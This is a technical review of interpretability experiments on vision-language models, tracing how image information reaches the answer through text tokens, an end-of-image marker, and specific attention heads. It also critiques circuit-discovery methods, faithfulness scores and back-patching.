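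If *d* were the stronger signal but wrongly pointed to K, while *t* correctly pointed to T, blocking the direct route would correct the answer. This might be why blocking it sometimes raised accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B gained the most, rising from 27.6 to 41.2 per cent on one set of localisation questions about photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct route can act as a noisy competitor.

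### Results that a simple backup does not explain

LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this account less well. Patching indicated that it recognises shapes by the direct route, as the other models do, but blocking that route lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 points. Blocking the text tokens from the image lowered its accuracy from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as its score with no picture. If the route through the text tokens were only a backup that the model does not normally use, blocking it should not have lowered accuracy so much.

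One possible explanation is that the text tokens pass on the location that the final token should attend to. Patching could not reveal this because the shapes are in the same position in the original and counterfactual drawings, but blocking the text tokens from the image would remove the location. Another possibility is that text tokens with no visual input put the model in a state it never encountered in training, much as InternVL2 began to output apologies when its prompt tokens were blocked from the image. Either could also explain some of the 60 per cent fall that Zhang and colleagues found in the first few layers. Patching with counterfactuals that change the shape's position as well as the shape itself would help to decide between them.

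The results for spatial relations in Qwen3-VL-4B are similarly puzzling. Patching showed that the final token gets its answer from the text tokens, yet blocking its attention to those tokens lowered the score by at most 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues never blocked or patched special tokens, such as the markers that separate the question from the reply. These markers come after the question, so they can attend to its tokens and pass the information on. The model may also have returned to the direct route, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

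The same markers can read the image. The route that Salazar and colleagues call direct could therefore pass through a marker, since their results rule out only a route through the question's own words. Their groups also cover all attention heads at once, so finding which heads carry the information takes further experiments.

### How much of the answer is in the question's tokens

Wu, Zhang and Zhou took a different approach and estimated how much information each group of tokens contains about the answer. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, averaged the image tokens into one vector *X_V* and the question's tokens into another, *X_L*, at each layer of two LLaVA models. They then divided the information that the two vectors provide about a target *Y* into four parts:

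$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

*R* is redundant information, which either vector provides alone. *U_V* is information available only from the image vector, and *U_L* is information available only from the question vector. *S* is synergy, the information available only when both vectors are combined. Calculating these quantities directly from vectors with thousands of entries is impractical, so the researchers compressed the vectors, transformed them to follow an approximately normal distribution and used a formula for normal distributions.

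In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the part found only in the question's tokens averaged 82.4 per cent of the total, and the part found only in the image tokens averaged 6.4 per cent. The question-only part rose sharply from about layer 19. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into language early and then reasons in language. They report synergy below 2 per cent in their abstract, but their figures for individual question types average about 6 per cent.

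The 82 per cent figure is weak evidence for the text-mediated route. LLaVA's image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so they may encode the whole scene without marking the part the user asked about. The question's tokens would then predict the answer much better than the image tokens, even if the final token took the visual details directly from the image tokens. Averaging several hundred image tokens also blurs the few that matter. The estimates are also doubtful. Wu and colleagues describe the target as a discrete label in one place and as the correct answer's logit in another. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, but their total for yes-or-no questions is 13.6 bits. They advise caution about the absolute values.

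Wu and colleagues also blocked the question's tokens from accessing the image at every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. If *U_L* measured visual evidence that had moved into those tokens, it should have fallen, but for questions about spatial relations it rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. They interpret this as the model compensating by using more information. But tokens with no access to the image have almost no way of acquiring visual evidence, so a large part of *U_L* probably reflects something else, such as differences between the questions.

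### Visual information from earlier questions

Prompts with several questions give more direct evidence that text tokens carry useful visual information. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, put up to 16 questions about one photograph into a single prompt and had 22 models answer them all at the end. Each model corrected between 15.4 and 29.8 per cent of the mistakes it had made when asked the same questions one at a time, although it also got some previously correct answers wrong. For questions after the first, the average correction rate was 22.3 per cent when the preceding questions were about the same photograph, 15.7 per cent when they were unrelated text problems, and 13.7 per cent when they were about another picture.

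The wording of earlier questions could give hints about the scene. To test whether this explained all of the improvement, Guo and colleagues kept the earlier questions visible but blocked their tokens from attending to the image. Accuracy fell in all 14 models where this was possible, by 1.77 points on average, and about a quarter of the answers that the earlier questions had corrected became wrong again. The improvement therefore came partly from visual information carried by the earlier questions' tokens. The earlier questions also helped with objects in parts of the picture that none of them had asked about.

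This information also affected the models' attention to the image. Guo and colleagues measured the ratio of the attention from the current question's last token to the relevant object to its attention to random areas of the same size. In Qwen3-VL-2B, this ratio was 1.17 times as high with earlier questions as without them, but only 1.05 times as high when those questions could not attend to the image. This factor fell in every model, though in Gemma-4-E2B only from 1.55 to 1.53.

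They then applied the block a few layers at a time, and it did the most damage in the early to middle layers. Attention to the relevant object fell most in a range that began 3 to 11 layers later. Information in the text tokens appears to help the model find the right image tokens, which it then reads, so the two routes don't seem to be completely separate. The effect on accuracy is small, though knockout may understate how often the models use this information.

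### A single token between image and text

In some models, image information reaches the text mainly through a special token that marks the end of the image. *The Narrow Gate* compares two native multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3, with several models built on existing language models. All of them have this end-of-image token. The researchers blocked text tokens from attending either to this token or to all the image tokens before it. The table gives the scores for three models (higher is better, and each column uses its own measure).

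| Model | Blocked | Questions | Captions | Naming animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
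| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Chameleon could hardly name an animal without the marker, but did as well as usual without the image tokens. Its answers to questions depended on both. The marker comes before the question, so its summary of the picture can't be tailored to what the user asks, and any details it omits would have to come from the image tokens. Emu3 did worse on questions without the image tokens than without the marker, so the marker is not its only important source.

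Patching supported the knockout results. When the researchers copied the marker's residual stream from a photograph of one animal into a run on a photograph of another, Chameleon favoured the copied animal in about 90 per cent of cases and Emu3 in about 75 per cent. The same patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA. Chameleon therefore uses the marker to name animals, and the marker is necessary for that task. There was no sign of the backup that Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL. An experiment that left special tokens out of its groups would miss Chameleon's main route.

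The architecture does not force a model to depend on the marker, since fine-tuning with the marker blocked restored most of the lost performance. The model learned to pass visual information through other tokens. The researchers suggest three causes for the original dependence: training from scratch on images and text, learning to generate images, and dividing images into codes that capture low-level detail. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Gemma 3 shares only the early training on images, so it would take a separate test to find out whether its end-of-image marker plays a similar role.

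## Attention heads that find, track and read image regions

Experiments on whole groups of tokens can show which route the letter took, but not which attention heads moved it. Gandikota and colleagues patched individual heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads across 36 layers. They give the most detailed account so far of how a model answers the star question. A few heads find the panel with the star, others carry its location to the final token, and still others use that location to fetch the letter.

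### A different letter for every hypothesis

The researchers start the model's reply with "Answer:", so the final token is the colon. They patch activations from one run, the source, into another, the target. The two images contain the same four shapes in different orders, with eight different letters, and the two questions ask for different shapes. A pair built to these rules could look like this:

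| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Shape asked for | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | circle, R | star, T | heart, P | square, K | star | T |
| Source | star, B | circle, M | square, G | heart, D | heart | D |

The target's answer after the patch shows what the copied activation contained:

- T means that it contained nothing that changed the answer.
- D means that it contained the source's finished answer.
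- K means that it contained the location of the source's answer, panel 4, and the model read the target's own letter there.
- P means that it contained the source's request, so the model looked for a heart in the target image.
- R means that it contained the source's layout, so the model still looked for a star but went to panel 1, where the source has one.

The answer K also rules out another possible method, in which the model links every letter to its surrounding shape and picks the letter linked to "star". A model using this method should not answer K, because K is inside a square and neither question asks about squares.

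Gandikota and colleagues copied the colon's whole residual stream at different layers. The answer stayed T up to layer 20, changed to K in up to 78.6 per cent of cases between layers 23 and 29, and was almost always D from layer 30. The final token therefore holds the answer's location before it holds the letter. They call this representation of the location alone a pointer.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched one part of a head at a time. A query patch changes what the head searches for. A key patch makes the head compare its own query with the source's image tokens, so it may read from a different place. A value patch changes what the head copies but not where it reads from, and an output patch replaces the head's final result.

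They ranked all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs, used another 100 pairs to decide how many heads to patch together, and measured the final effect on 500 new pairs. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

### From the word "star" to the letter

The search found four groups of heads. The last group matters only when the answer is a word, so it needed a separate task.

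| Heads | Number | Layers | What the patch replaced | Expected change | Success (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 16 | 15–21 | Outputs at the shape word | Answer moves to the source's location | 85.9 | at most 0.1 |
| Relay | 16 | mostly 19–23 | Values read by the colon from earlier text | Answer moves to the source's location | 87.5 | at most 0.1 |
| Gaze | 32 | 19–34 | Queries at the colon | Answer moves to the source's location | 74.0 | 0.0 |
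| Language | 16 | 19–35 | Outputs at the last token and each generated token | Answer switches to the source's language | 95.3 | 0.0 |

Binding heads match the word "star" to a panel. Replacing the queries of eight heads at that word made the model answer P in 81.0 per cent of cases, so the queries encode the request. Giving eight heads the image keys from the source made it answer R in 83.1 per cent, so the keys encode the layout. With both patches together, it answered K in 95.0 per cent. When the binding heads received the source's image values instead, the answer stayed T in 95.4 per cent, because they still read panel 2 and retrieved its location, which is the same in both images, rather than its letter.

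Relay heads carry the pointer from the shape word to the colon. Gandikota and colleagues tested whether these heads carry what the binding heads produced. They patched only the binding heads in one run, then fed the resulting values to the relay heads in an otherwise unchanged target run. The answer moved to K in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads the original values, the answer returned to T in 99.8 per cent of cases. When they blocked the relay heads' access to the text, only 7.8 per cent of answers were correct.

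Gaze heads use the pointer to read the picture. Patching the binding heads had no effect in 98.4 per cent of cases when the gaze heads' queries kept their original values. When the gaze heads instead read the source's image values, the model gave the source's letter from the target's panel (M in the example) 93.7 per cent of the time. This is the internal equivalent of giving a tool-using model a crop with a different letter, and here the answer does change to match.

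The test of language heads used coloured shapes because a letter is the same in English and German, so it can't show which language the model is answering in. The questions were in English, German, French and Chinese. When the researchers copied the gaze heads' outputs from a source run with a different image and language into a target run, the model named the source's shape in 82.0 per cent of cases, always in the target's language. Copying the language heads' outputs changed the language of the answer but never the shape. The last three MLPs appear to produce the word itself, since holding them at their original values reduced the language heads' effect from 95.3 to 0.9 per cent.

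The binding heads worked about as well or better when the question named a colour or an object category, but the gaze heads are more specialised than their name suggests. When each panel contained a three-letter word and only the shape word and the gaze heads could attend to the image, the model wrote the correct word in 16.1 per cent of cases and only the first letter in 79.9 per cent. For drawn objects, patching the outputs of the same 32 gaze heads changed the answer to the source's object in 9.8 per cent of cases, while patching 32 heads found by a new search did so in 86.1 per cent.

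### Why blocking the gaze heads changes so little

When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads at the colon from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2 per cent of cases. To check whether other heads at the colon were compensating, the researchers repeated the query search with the gaze heads blocked. The top 128 candidates moved the answer to the source's location in only 5.6 per cent of cases. With every head at the colon blocked from the image, 98.5 per cent of answers were still correct, so the model did not need to attend to the image from the colon.

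The model could get the letter from the text. Seven tokens lie between "star" and the colon: the question mark, the markers and line breaks between the user's turn and the model's, and the word "Answer". The model also reads the letter from the image at these tokens. Blocking them alone left 96.4 per cent of answers correct, but blocking the gaze heads as well left only 2.6 per cent correct.

These tokens come before the colon, so blocking heads at the colon cannot change what the tokens contain. They must therefore pick up the letter in ordinary runs too. It is less clear how much the colon normally uses their copy. When the researchers patched the gaze heads' queries, the earlier tokens still held T, yet the answer followed the gaze heads to K in 74.0 per cent of cases. The competing copy of T may be one reason the figure was not higher. Adding more gaze heads to the patch, up to 256, did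 not raise it.

This is a specific example of the text-mediated backup that Salazar and colleagues found with larger groups of tokens. The backup may run through the special markers that Salazar and colleagues left out of their experiments, but Gandikota and colleagues blocked the seven tokens together, so their results don't show which ones matter.

### Keeping track of a list

If four of six panels contain a star, the model can be asked for the letter inside each one. It writes the letters from left to right, separated by commas, and chooses each new letter at the most recent comma. At each comma, it has to work out again how far it has got from the letters it has already written. It can't keep updating a running tally, because a result computed at one token in layer 20 reaches later tokens only from layer 21 onwards. Each update would therefore need a later layer than the one before, and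 the model would soon run out of layers.

Gandikota and colleagues tested three forms this progress could take. In the source run, the model had written letters from panels 2 and 4. In the target run, the model was asked for a different shape, found in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and had written nothing. They copied the residual stream from the last comma in the source run to the colon in the target run.

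| If the comma holds | The target should answer from |
|---|---|
| A count ("two letters written") | Panel 3, its third match |
| A set ("panels 2 and 4 done") | Panel 1, its first match outside the set |
| A position ("done up to panel 4") | Panel 6, its first match after panel 4 |

At layers 13 to 18, the target mostly behaved as if it had received a count. It answered from panel 6 in 98.4 per cent of cases at layer 20 and 97.6 per cent at layer 21, and gave the answer predicted by a set in at most 1.2 per cent at either layer. Gandikota and colleagues call the position a cursor.

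The binding heads, which matched "star" to its panels, also set the cursor by matching a written letter to the panel it came from. At the token for the last written letter, the researchers replaced these heads' image keys with keys from an image in which that letter had moved from panel 3 to panel 4. The model then skipped panel 4 in 84.2 per cent of cases, while the same change to random heads never had this effect.

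The model uses a record of the earlier answers in its reply as well as a cursor. The researchers wrote the second matching letter and then the first into the reply. With only a cursor, now at the first match, the model would have repeated the second. Instead, it went on to the third in 87.2 per cent of lists. When the researchers stopped the comma from attending to the second match, the model repeated that letter in 52.8 per cent of the lists it had previously continued correctly. The patching test could easily miss the record of earlier answers because the target run had none to attend to.

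The model selects the next panel around layers 20 to 25, but no small group of heads seems to be responsible. The best set had 64 heads and changed the selection in 61.9 per cent of cases.

Most mistakes also arise at this step. On longer strips, with ten panels and seven matches, the model completed 75.8 per cent of lists without error, and its most common mistake was to skip a panel. When it skipped a panel after writing at least one letter, the binding heads always attended most to the correct panel for the letter just written. The gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4 per cent of skips, compared with 95.6 per cent of correct answers. These results come from measuring attention, not from patching, but they fit a failure to select the next panel better than a failure to keep track of the last one.

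### Heads chosen by effect and heads chosen by where they attend

Searching by patching is laborious, and attention offers a shortcut. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored every head by

$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where *A* with subscripts *k*, *k* is the attention that the final token pays to panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*. A head scores well only if it attends strongly to the image and moves to the right panel when the question changes.

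Gandikota and Bau then chose a panel and forced the 100 highest-scoring heads to attend to it. A language model judged that the answer described the chosen panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, against 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Forcing random heads did not redirect the answer, and forcing all 1,152 made the output unintelligible. Unlike a heatmap, this intervention shows that the heads, as a group, causally affect the answer.

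Patching found 32 gaze heads, 23 of which are among those 100. Gandikota and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing heads on the letter task. Because the original ranking came from comics, they also recomputed the gaze score on their own strips.

| Heads | Query patch moves the location (%) | Value patch changes the letter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by patching | 74.0 | 93.7 |
| Top 32 by attention on the letter task | 63.3 | 64.8 |
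| Top 100 by attention on the letter task | 65.3 | 93.4 |
| Top 100 by attention on comics | 64.2 | 50.0 |

The first column favours the heads chosen by patching, because the search for them used the same kind of patch, although on different pairs. The second column is a fairer comparison. Much of the difference between 93.7 and 50.0 per cent comes from the change of task, since heads chosen by attention on the letter task do as well as those chosen by patching, although it takes 100 of them rather than 32.

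Attention to the region being described has a bigger weakness as a way of finding heads. It identifies the heads that read the region but mostly misses those that determine where to read. The top 100 heads in the comic-strip ranking include only four of the 16 relay heads and none of the 16 language heads. They also include three of the 18 heads that the searches at the shape word selected, about what chance would give.

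### Earlier work on visual binding

Binding means keeping each object's features together, so that a red square and a blue circle do not become a blue square and a red circle. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave models an unfinished description of a picture, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", and had them describe the remaining object. In Qwen2-VL, they found heads in layers 12 to 16 that retrieve location codes, which they call position IDs, for the objects already named. Heads in layers 18 and 19 select the position ID of the remaining object, and heads in layers 20 to 27 fetch that object's features.

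The first and last of these steps correspond closely to the binding and gaze heads in Qwen3-VL. Assouel and colleagues also found small groups of heads for the middle step, but Gandikota and colleagues could not. This may be because Assouel and colleagues searched for the heads with only two objects, where selecting just means taking the other one. They tested seven models on realistic computer-generated scenes with two animals, and edited the position IDs to make each model name the colour of the other animal. At the best settings they tried, this worked over 79 per cent of the time for every model and type of head.

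Position IDs may also explain some binding errors. In the first version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), accuracy on 16 objects fell from 79 to 59 per cent when the objects shared more colours and shapes, and the location codes became weaker. Replacing the final token's state at layer 18 with the average state for the same location in easier pictures raised accuracy to 70 per cent. Some improvement is expected, since the patch supplies the correct location. The remaining gap suggests that a weak location code at that token is not the only problem.

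In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) investigated where the location codes come from, which neither group had set out to do. They trained simple classifiers on image tokens as they left the vision encoder. The classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether a token belonged to the first, second or third object in a row, and they divided the background into strips aligned with the objects. Such a classifier shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, so Cui and colleagues also patched the models. They concluded that the encoder is the main source of location information and that the language model adds a weaker version on the objects' tokens. Strengthening the encoder's signal across all image tokens corrected up to 55 per cent of the models' errors on photographs from COCO, a standard collection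 of everyday scenes.

Assouel and colleagues describe position IDs as localised in the image patches of each object, because editing the keys of those patches was enough to swap two objects. This doesn't rule out copies of the IDs in background patches. Gandikota and colleagues found signs that information spreads into the background when they removed the panels and scattered the shapes over a blank canvas. The model still named a shape's letter in all cases when they hid the area around the shape from every text token, and in 84.2 per cent of cases when they hid every image token closer to that shape than to any other. The binding, relay and gaze heads all worked on the canvas, but experiments that hide one region at a time depend on the borders between panels.

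### Other sizes, other families and photographs

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the head searches on three other sizes of Qwen3-VL, named by their billions of parameters.

| Test | 2B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) | 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding patch moves the location | 86.0 | 93.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| Relay patch moves the location, using values from a run with patched binding heads | 84.5 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 84.0 |
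| Gaze patch moves the location | 63.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| Answers still correct with gaze heads blocked from the image | 25.5 | 95.5 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Answers still correct with relay heads blocked from the text | 3.0 | 28.0 | 7.8 | 100.0 |
| Copied comma acts as a position, at the best layer | 22 | 53 | 98.4 | 100 |

All four models have heads that can move the pointer, but some models depend on these heads more than others. The 2B model has little to compensate when they are blocked, while the 32B model loses no answers when either its relay heads or its gaze heads are blocked. Only the two larger models have a clear cursor, and in the 2B model the copied comma acted mainly as a count.

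The researchers patched whole residual streams in five models from other families but did not search for heads, so it is unknown whether these models have binding, relay or gaze heads. All five lost at least 69 per cent of their answers when later tokens could not attend to the shape word. Patching the colon moved the location in 65.5 to 84.0 per cent of cases for LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3 and Pixtral, but only 30.5 per cent for Gemma-3-12B and 38.5 per cent for Idefics3, where chance is about 25 per cent. Gemma may spread its pointer over several tokens, although Cui and colleagues report that patching the last token of the smaller Gemma-3-4B did transfer an object's place in a row of three. Three of the five models, including Gemma, could do the list task, and the cursor was present in all three.

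The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions about COCO photographs, such as "What animals are in this image?" When they blocked the comma from attending to the first object's name, the model named that object again in 79.6 per cent of lists. The gaze heads at the comma also attended more to the object named next than to the one just named in 83.6 per cent of lists.

These results show that the model uses the words it has written to track its progress, but not that it tracks a position in the picture. Blocking both the last answer and the comma from the image left only 18.2 per cent of next answers unchanged on the strips, compared with 62.7 per cent on photographs, perhaps because a word such as "dog" already identifies what the model has covered. The model also orders objects differently in photographs. It named the larger of two objects first in 70.8 per cent of pairs and the one further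 left first in only 53.1 per cent, so it does not simply move from left to right.

Changes in wording can also shift the tokens at which the mechanism operates. When two more sentences followed the shape word, patching the binding heads at that word worked in only 52.0 per cent of cases. Also patching them at the question tokens that followed raised this to 87.0 per cent. Testing only the shape word would have underestimated how much these heads still contributed.

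The synthetic task doesn't test other parts of the process. The researchers kept only pairs that the model answered correctly, and removed five letters that it often misread. Before this filtering, most of the model's errors were letters that appeared nowhere in the image, such as O for Q. In 97.6 per cent of these errors, the heads from the comic-strip ranking were attending to the right panel. The model evidently misread the letter despite a correct pointer, and the account explains little about how recognition works. The task also doesn't require calculation or put the picture in conflict with what the model already knows.

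Even the cursor may not be specific to vision. Gandikota and colleagues described six panels in words, with no image, and asked the model for the same list. Copying the comma's state made the model skip an item in 86 per cent of cases, nearly as often as with pictures. A new search found 16 heads that set the cursor, seven of which were binding heads from the picture task. The text-only Qwen3-8B completed 32 per cent of these lists correctly, so the researchers could not tell whether the mechanism existed before the vision-language model learned to use images.

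## Circuits for the same task in pictures and in words

Nikankin and colleagues had already compared pictures with written lists on a larger scale than Gandikota and colleagues, who studied one small group of heads. Vision-language models usually count the trees in a typed list more accurately than the trees in a picture. Nikankin's team asked whether a model uses the same components for both versions, and why it does worse on the picture. They used circuit discovery, which scores every component by its effect on the answer and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it needs no prior hypothesis about what a component carries.

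### Finding a circuit

Nikankin and colleagues treat an attention head or MLP neuron as a separate component at each position in the input. They pair each prompt with a counterfactual, a randomly chosen prompt for the same task that has a different answer. Activation patching could then measure each component's effect on the logit difference between the two answers. But it takes one run per component, and Gemma 3 4B has 89 million MLP neuron components at the 256 image tokens alone.

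Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all these effects together. The score of component *u* is

$$E(u) = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{\,e'+\frac{i}{k}(e-e')}\right|$$

where *a* and *a′* are the component's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts, LD is the logit difference, and *e* and *e′* are the input vectors of the two prompts. In words, the score is the change in the component's activation multiplied by how strongly the logit difference responds to that activation. The method called integrated gradients averages this response over several blends of the two inputs, here *k* = 5, ending with the original.

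Suppose a head's activation is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The logit difference rises by 4 per unit of activation until the activation reaches 0.5, and then stays level. Patching the head would lower the logit difference by 2, but a method that used only the gradient at the original prompt would score the head at zero, because the gradient there is zero. If the activation changes evenly across the blends, the five gradients are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0. The head's score is their average, 1.6, which is much closer to the true effect of 2.

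The estimate can still be wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the simpler, single-gradient version in text-only models. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and very little from the patched component itself. Adding a term for the curvature of that response reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. A large curvature term also indicates that a component's estimate needs checking.

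A component that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero, even if the model cannot do the task without it. For example, any neurons that detect that the question calls for a number will not appear in the circuit if both prompts call for one. A circuit therefore explains only the difference between the prompts and the counterfactuals that the researchers chose, not everything in the network that the task depends on.

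### The circuit faithfulness score

After ranking the components, Nikankin and colleagues keep a chosen share from the top of the list and ablate the rest by giving them their activations from the counterfactual run. This step uses real interventions, on prompts that the ranking did not use, so a badly wrong ranking would show up as a poor score. The circuit faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

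averaged over prompts. Suppose the full model prefers T to K by a logit difference of 4.0. With every component ablated, the model is in effect answering the counterfactual prompt, so it prefers K and the logit difference is −4.0. With only the circuit intact, the logit difference is 2.8. The score is (2.8 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 0.85, which passes the threshold of 80 per cent that the researchers set. They use the smallest circuit that passes.

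In this example, a circuit that left the model undecided between T and K would still score 0.5. The scale depends on the ablation. If ablating everything had left the logit difference at 0 and the circuit still reached 2.8, the score would be 0.70 and the circuit would fail. Other researchers replace activations with zeros or averages. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

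The score measures how much of the model's performance a set of components preserves. It does not test any description of what those components do, so it is narrower than the faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted from an explanation. A high score also does not mean that the circuit is a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. One circuit found on this mixture in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. Scores can therefore fall below 0, and they can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

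### Five tasks in two forms

Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks with a text version and a picture version of each. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. These are the results for Gemma:

| Task | Text version | Picture version | Accuracy, text / picture (%) | Circuit size, text / picture (% of components) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of seven objects | Generated image of objects | 89.3 / 73.4 | 5 / 20 |
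| Arithmetic | Typed calculation | The calculation as an image | 99.0 / 87.5 | 2 / 5 |
| Ordering | Description of four coloured objects | Rendered scene of four objects | 76.1 / 46.0 | 2 / 7 |
| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph | 80.7 / 66.5 | 5 / 20 |
| Sentiment | Caption of a scene | Generated image of a scene | 98.7 / 92.6 | 10 / 20 |

Gemma and Qwen2-VL did better on the text version of every task, while Pixtral did better on the picture versions of counting and ordering. In all three models, the picture circuits were at least as large as the text circuits, partly because a picture takes up more positions. None of these circuits is small enough to read as an explanation, since even 2 per cent of the components in a model this size can be more than a million.

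The researchers divided each circuit into three parts: the components at the data positions (the picture, or the text that replaces it), those at the question's tokens and those at the final token. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, rescaled so that random circuits of the same sizes would score 0 and identical circuits 1. They ignored location when comparing components at the data positions, because no word in a list corresponds to a particular patch of a picture.

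The average overlap was 18 per cent. It was almost zero at the data positions, 12 per cent at the question's tokens and 38 per cent at the final token. Nikankin and colleagues describe the circuits as relatively disjoint, but the measure makes them look more separate than they are. Two circuits of 100 components each that share 30 have an overlap of 30/170, or 18 per cent. Measured the same way but without the correction for chance, the two sets of 16 cursor heads that Gandikota and colleagues found, which have seven heads in common, overlap by 28 per cent. Differences in size also limit how high the overlap can be. If one circuit has 20 components and the other 80, the overlap cannot exceed 25 per cent, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

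Circuits can also overlap little when the task is the same. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two discovery methods to the same tasks in text-only models, and the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by only 16 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues used one method throughout, so this figure is not a direct baseline for theirs. A better baseline would be the overlap between two circuits found from separate halves of the same picture prompts.

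### Swapping parts between circuits

Different components can do the same job, so the researchers also tested whether parts of the two circuits were interchangeable. They swapped the choice of components, not their activations. For a typed counting question, they kept the text circuit's components at the list and the final token, but used the picture circuit's components at the question's tokens. Everything else received counterfactual activations, as before. They computed the faithfulness score, ran the reverse test on pictures, and averaged the two scores. On their scale, 1 is the original circuit's score and 0 is the score with randomly chosen components in the swapped part.

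Swapping the question parts or the final-token parts between the two circuits made little difference to the score. The components that process "How many trees are there?" about a picture can therefore largely replace those that process a question about a list, although few components belong to both circuits. Swapping the data parts reduced the score to chance in every task.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the difference in accuracy comes mainly from how the data is processed. The swap alone doesn't establish this. Components that read the word "tree" wouldn't be expected to recognise a drawing of a tree, so the data parts would fail the test even in a model that counted equally well in pictures and in words. To link the difference in processing to the errors, the researchers needed an intervention that changed the data positions and improved the answers.

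### Back-patching

The researchers began by comparing the residual streams of the image tokens with those of the matching text. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the text version at the same layer, then averaged these similarities. The average rose through the network and peaked in late layers, after the relevant information from the picture had moved to the question's tokens. They suspected that the image tokens reach a form the rest of the model can use well, but too late.

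Back-patching tests this by making late-layer image activations available sooner to the tokens that follow the image. The experimenter runs the model once and stores the image tokens' activations from a late layer. In a second run, the experimenter replaces the image tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the stored ones, and the model continues from there. The patch covers one, three or five neighbouring layers. Gemma's best result on the counting task came from moving activations from layer 36 to layer 5.

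Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32 per cent of the gap between pictures and text. Without Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment, the average would be about 3.7 points. Factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Repeating the procedure lowered accuracy in almost every case, which the researchers attribute to activations drifting away from those that occurred in training.

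Back-patching also passes the image tokens through some layers twice, so extra computation could explain the gains. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, whose tokens are in textual form from the start. Text scores gained less than image scores in about 79 per cent of cases. But many text scores had little room to rise. Qwen2-VL already solved 99.2 per cent of the typed calculations, so back-patching could add at most 0.8 percentage points, compared with a possible 32.4 for pictures. The control would be more convincing on text tasks hard enough to leave similar room for improvement.

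The choice of layers may also have inflated the reported gains. The researchers tried many combinations of source layer, destination layer and window size for each model and task, and reported the best. They don't describe testing the chosen combination on a separate set of prompts. With hundreds of combinations, some will do well by luck. Qwen2-VL's gain of 2.1 points on sentiment corresponds to about five of the 245 prompts.

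In a larger test on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma. Random variation matters much less with that many questions, so the improvement is probably real. But the researchers again searched for good settings, so its size on new questions with the layers fixed in advance remains uncertain.

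In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) give a different account of image tokens, based mainly on the 18-layer PaliGemma. They report that these tokens are already meaningful when they enter the decoder and change little afterwards. Copying image tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 hardly changed the output distribution, with an average KL divergence of 0.20 (zero means identical distributions). Copying text tokens between the same layers gave 34.23. If image tokens are useful from the start, back-patching may help for some reason other than late alignment with text.

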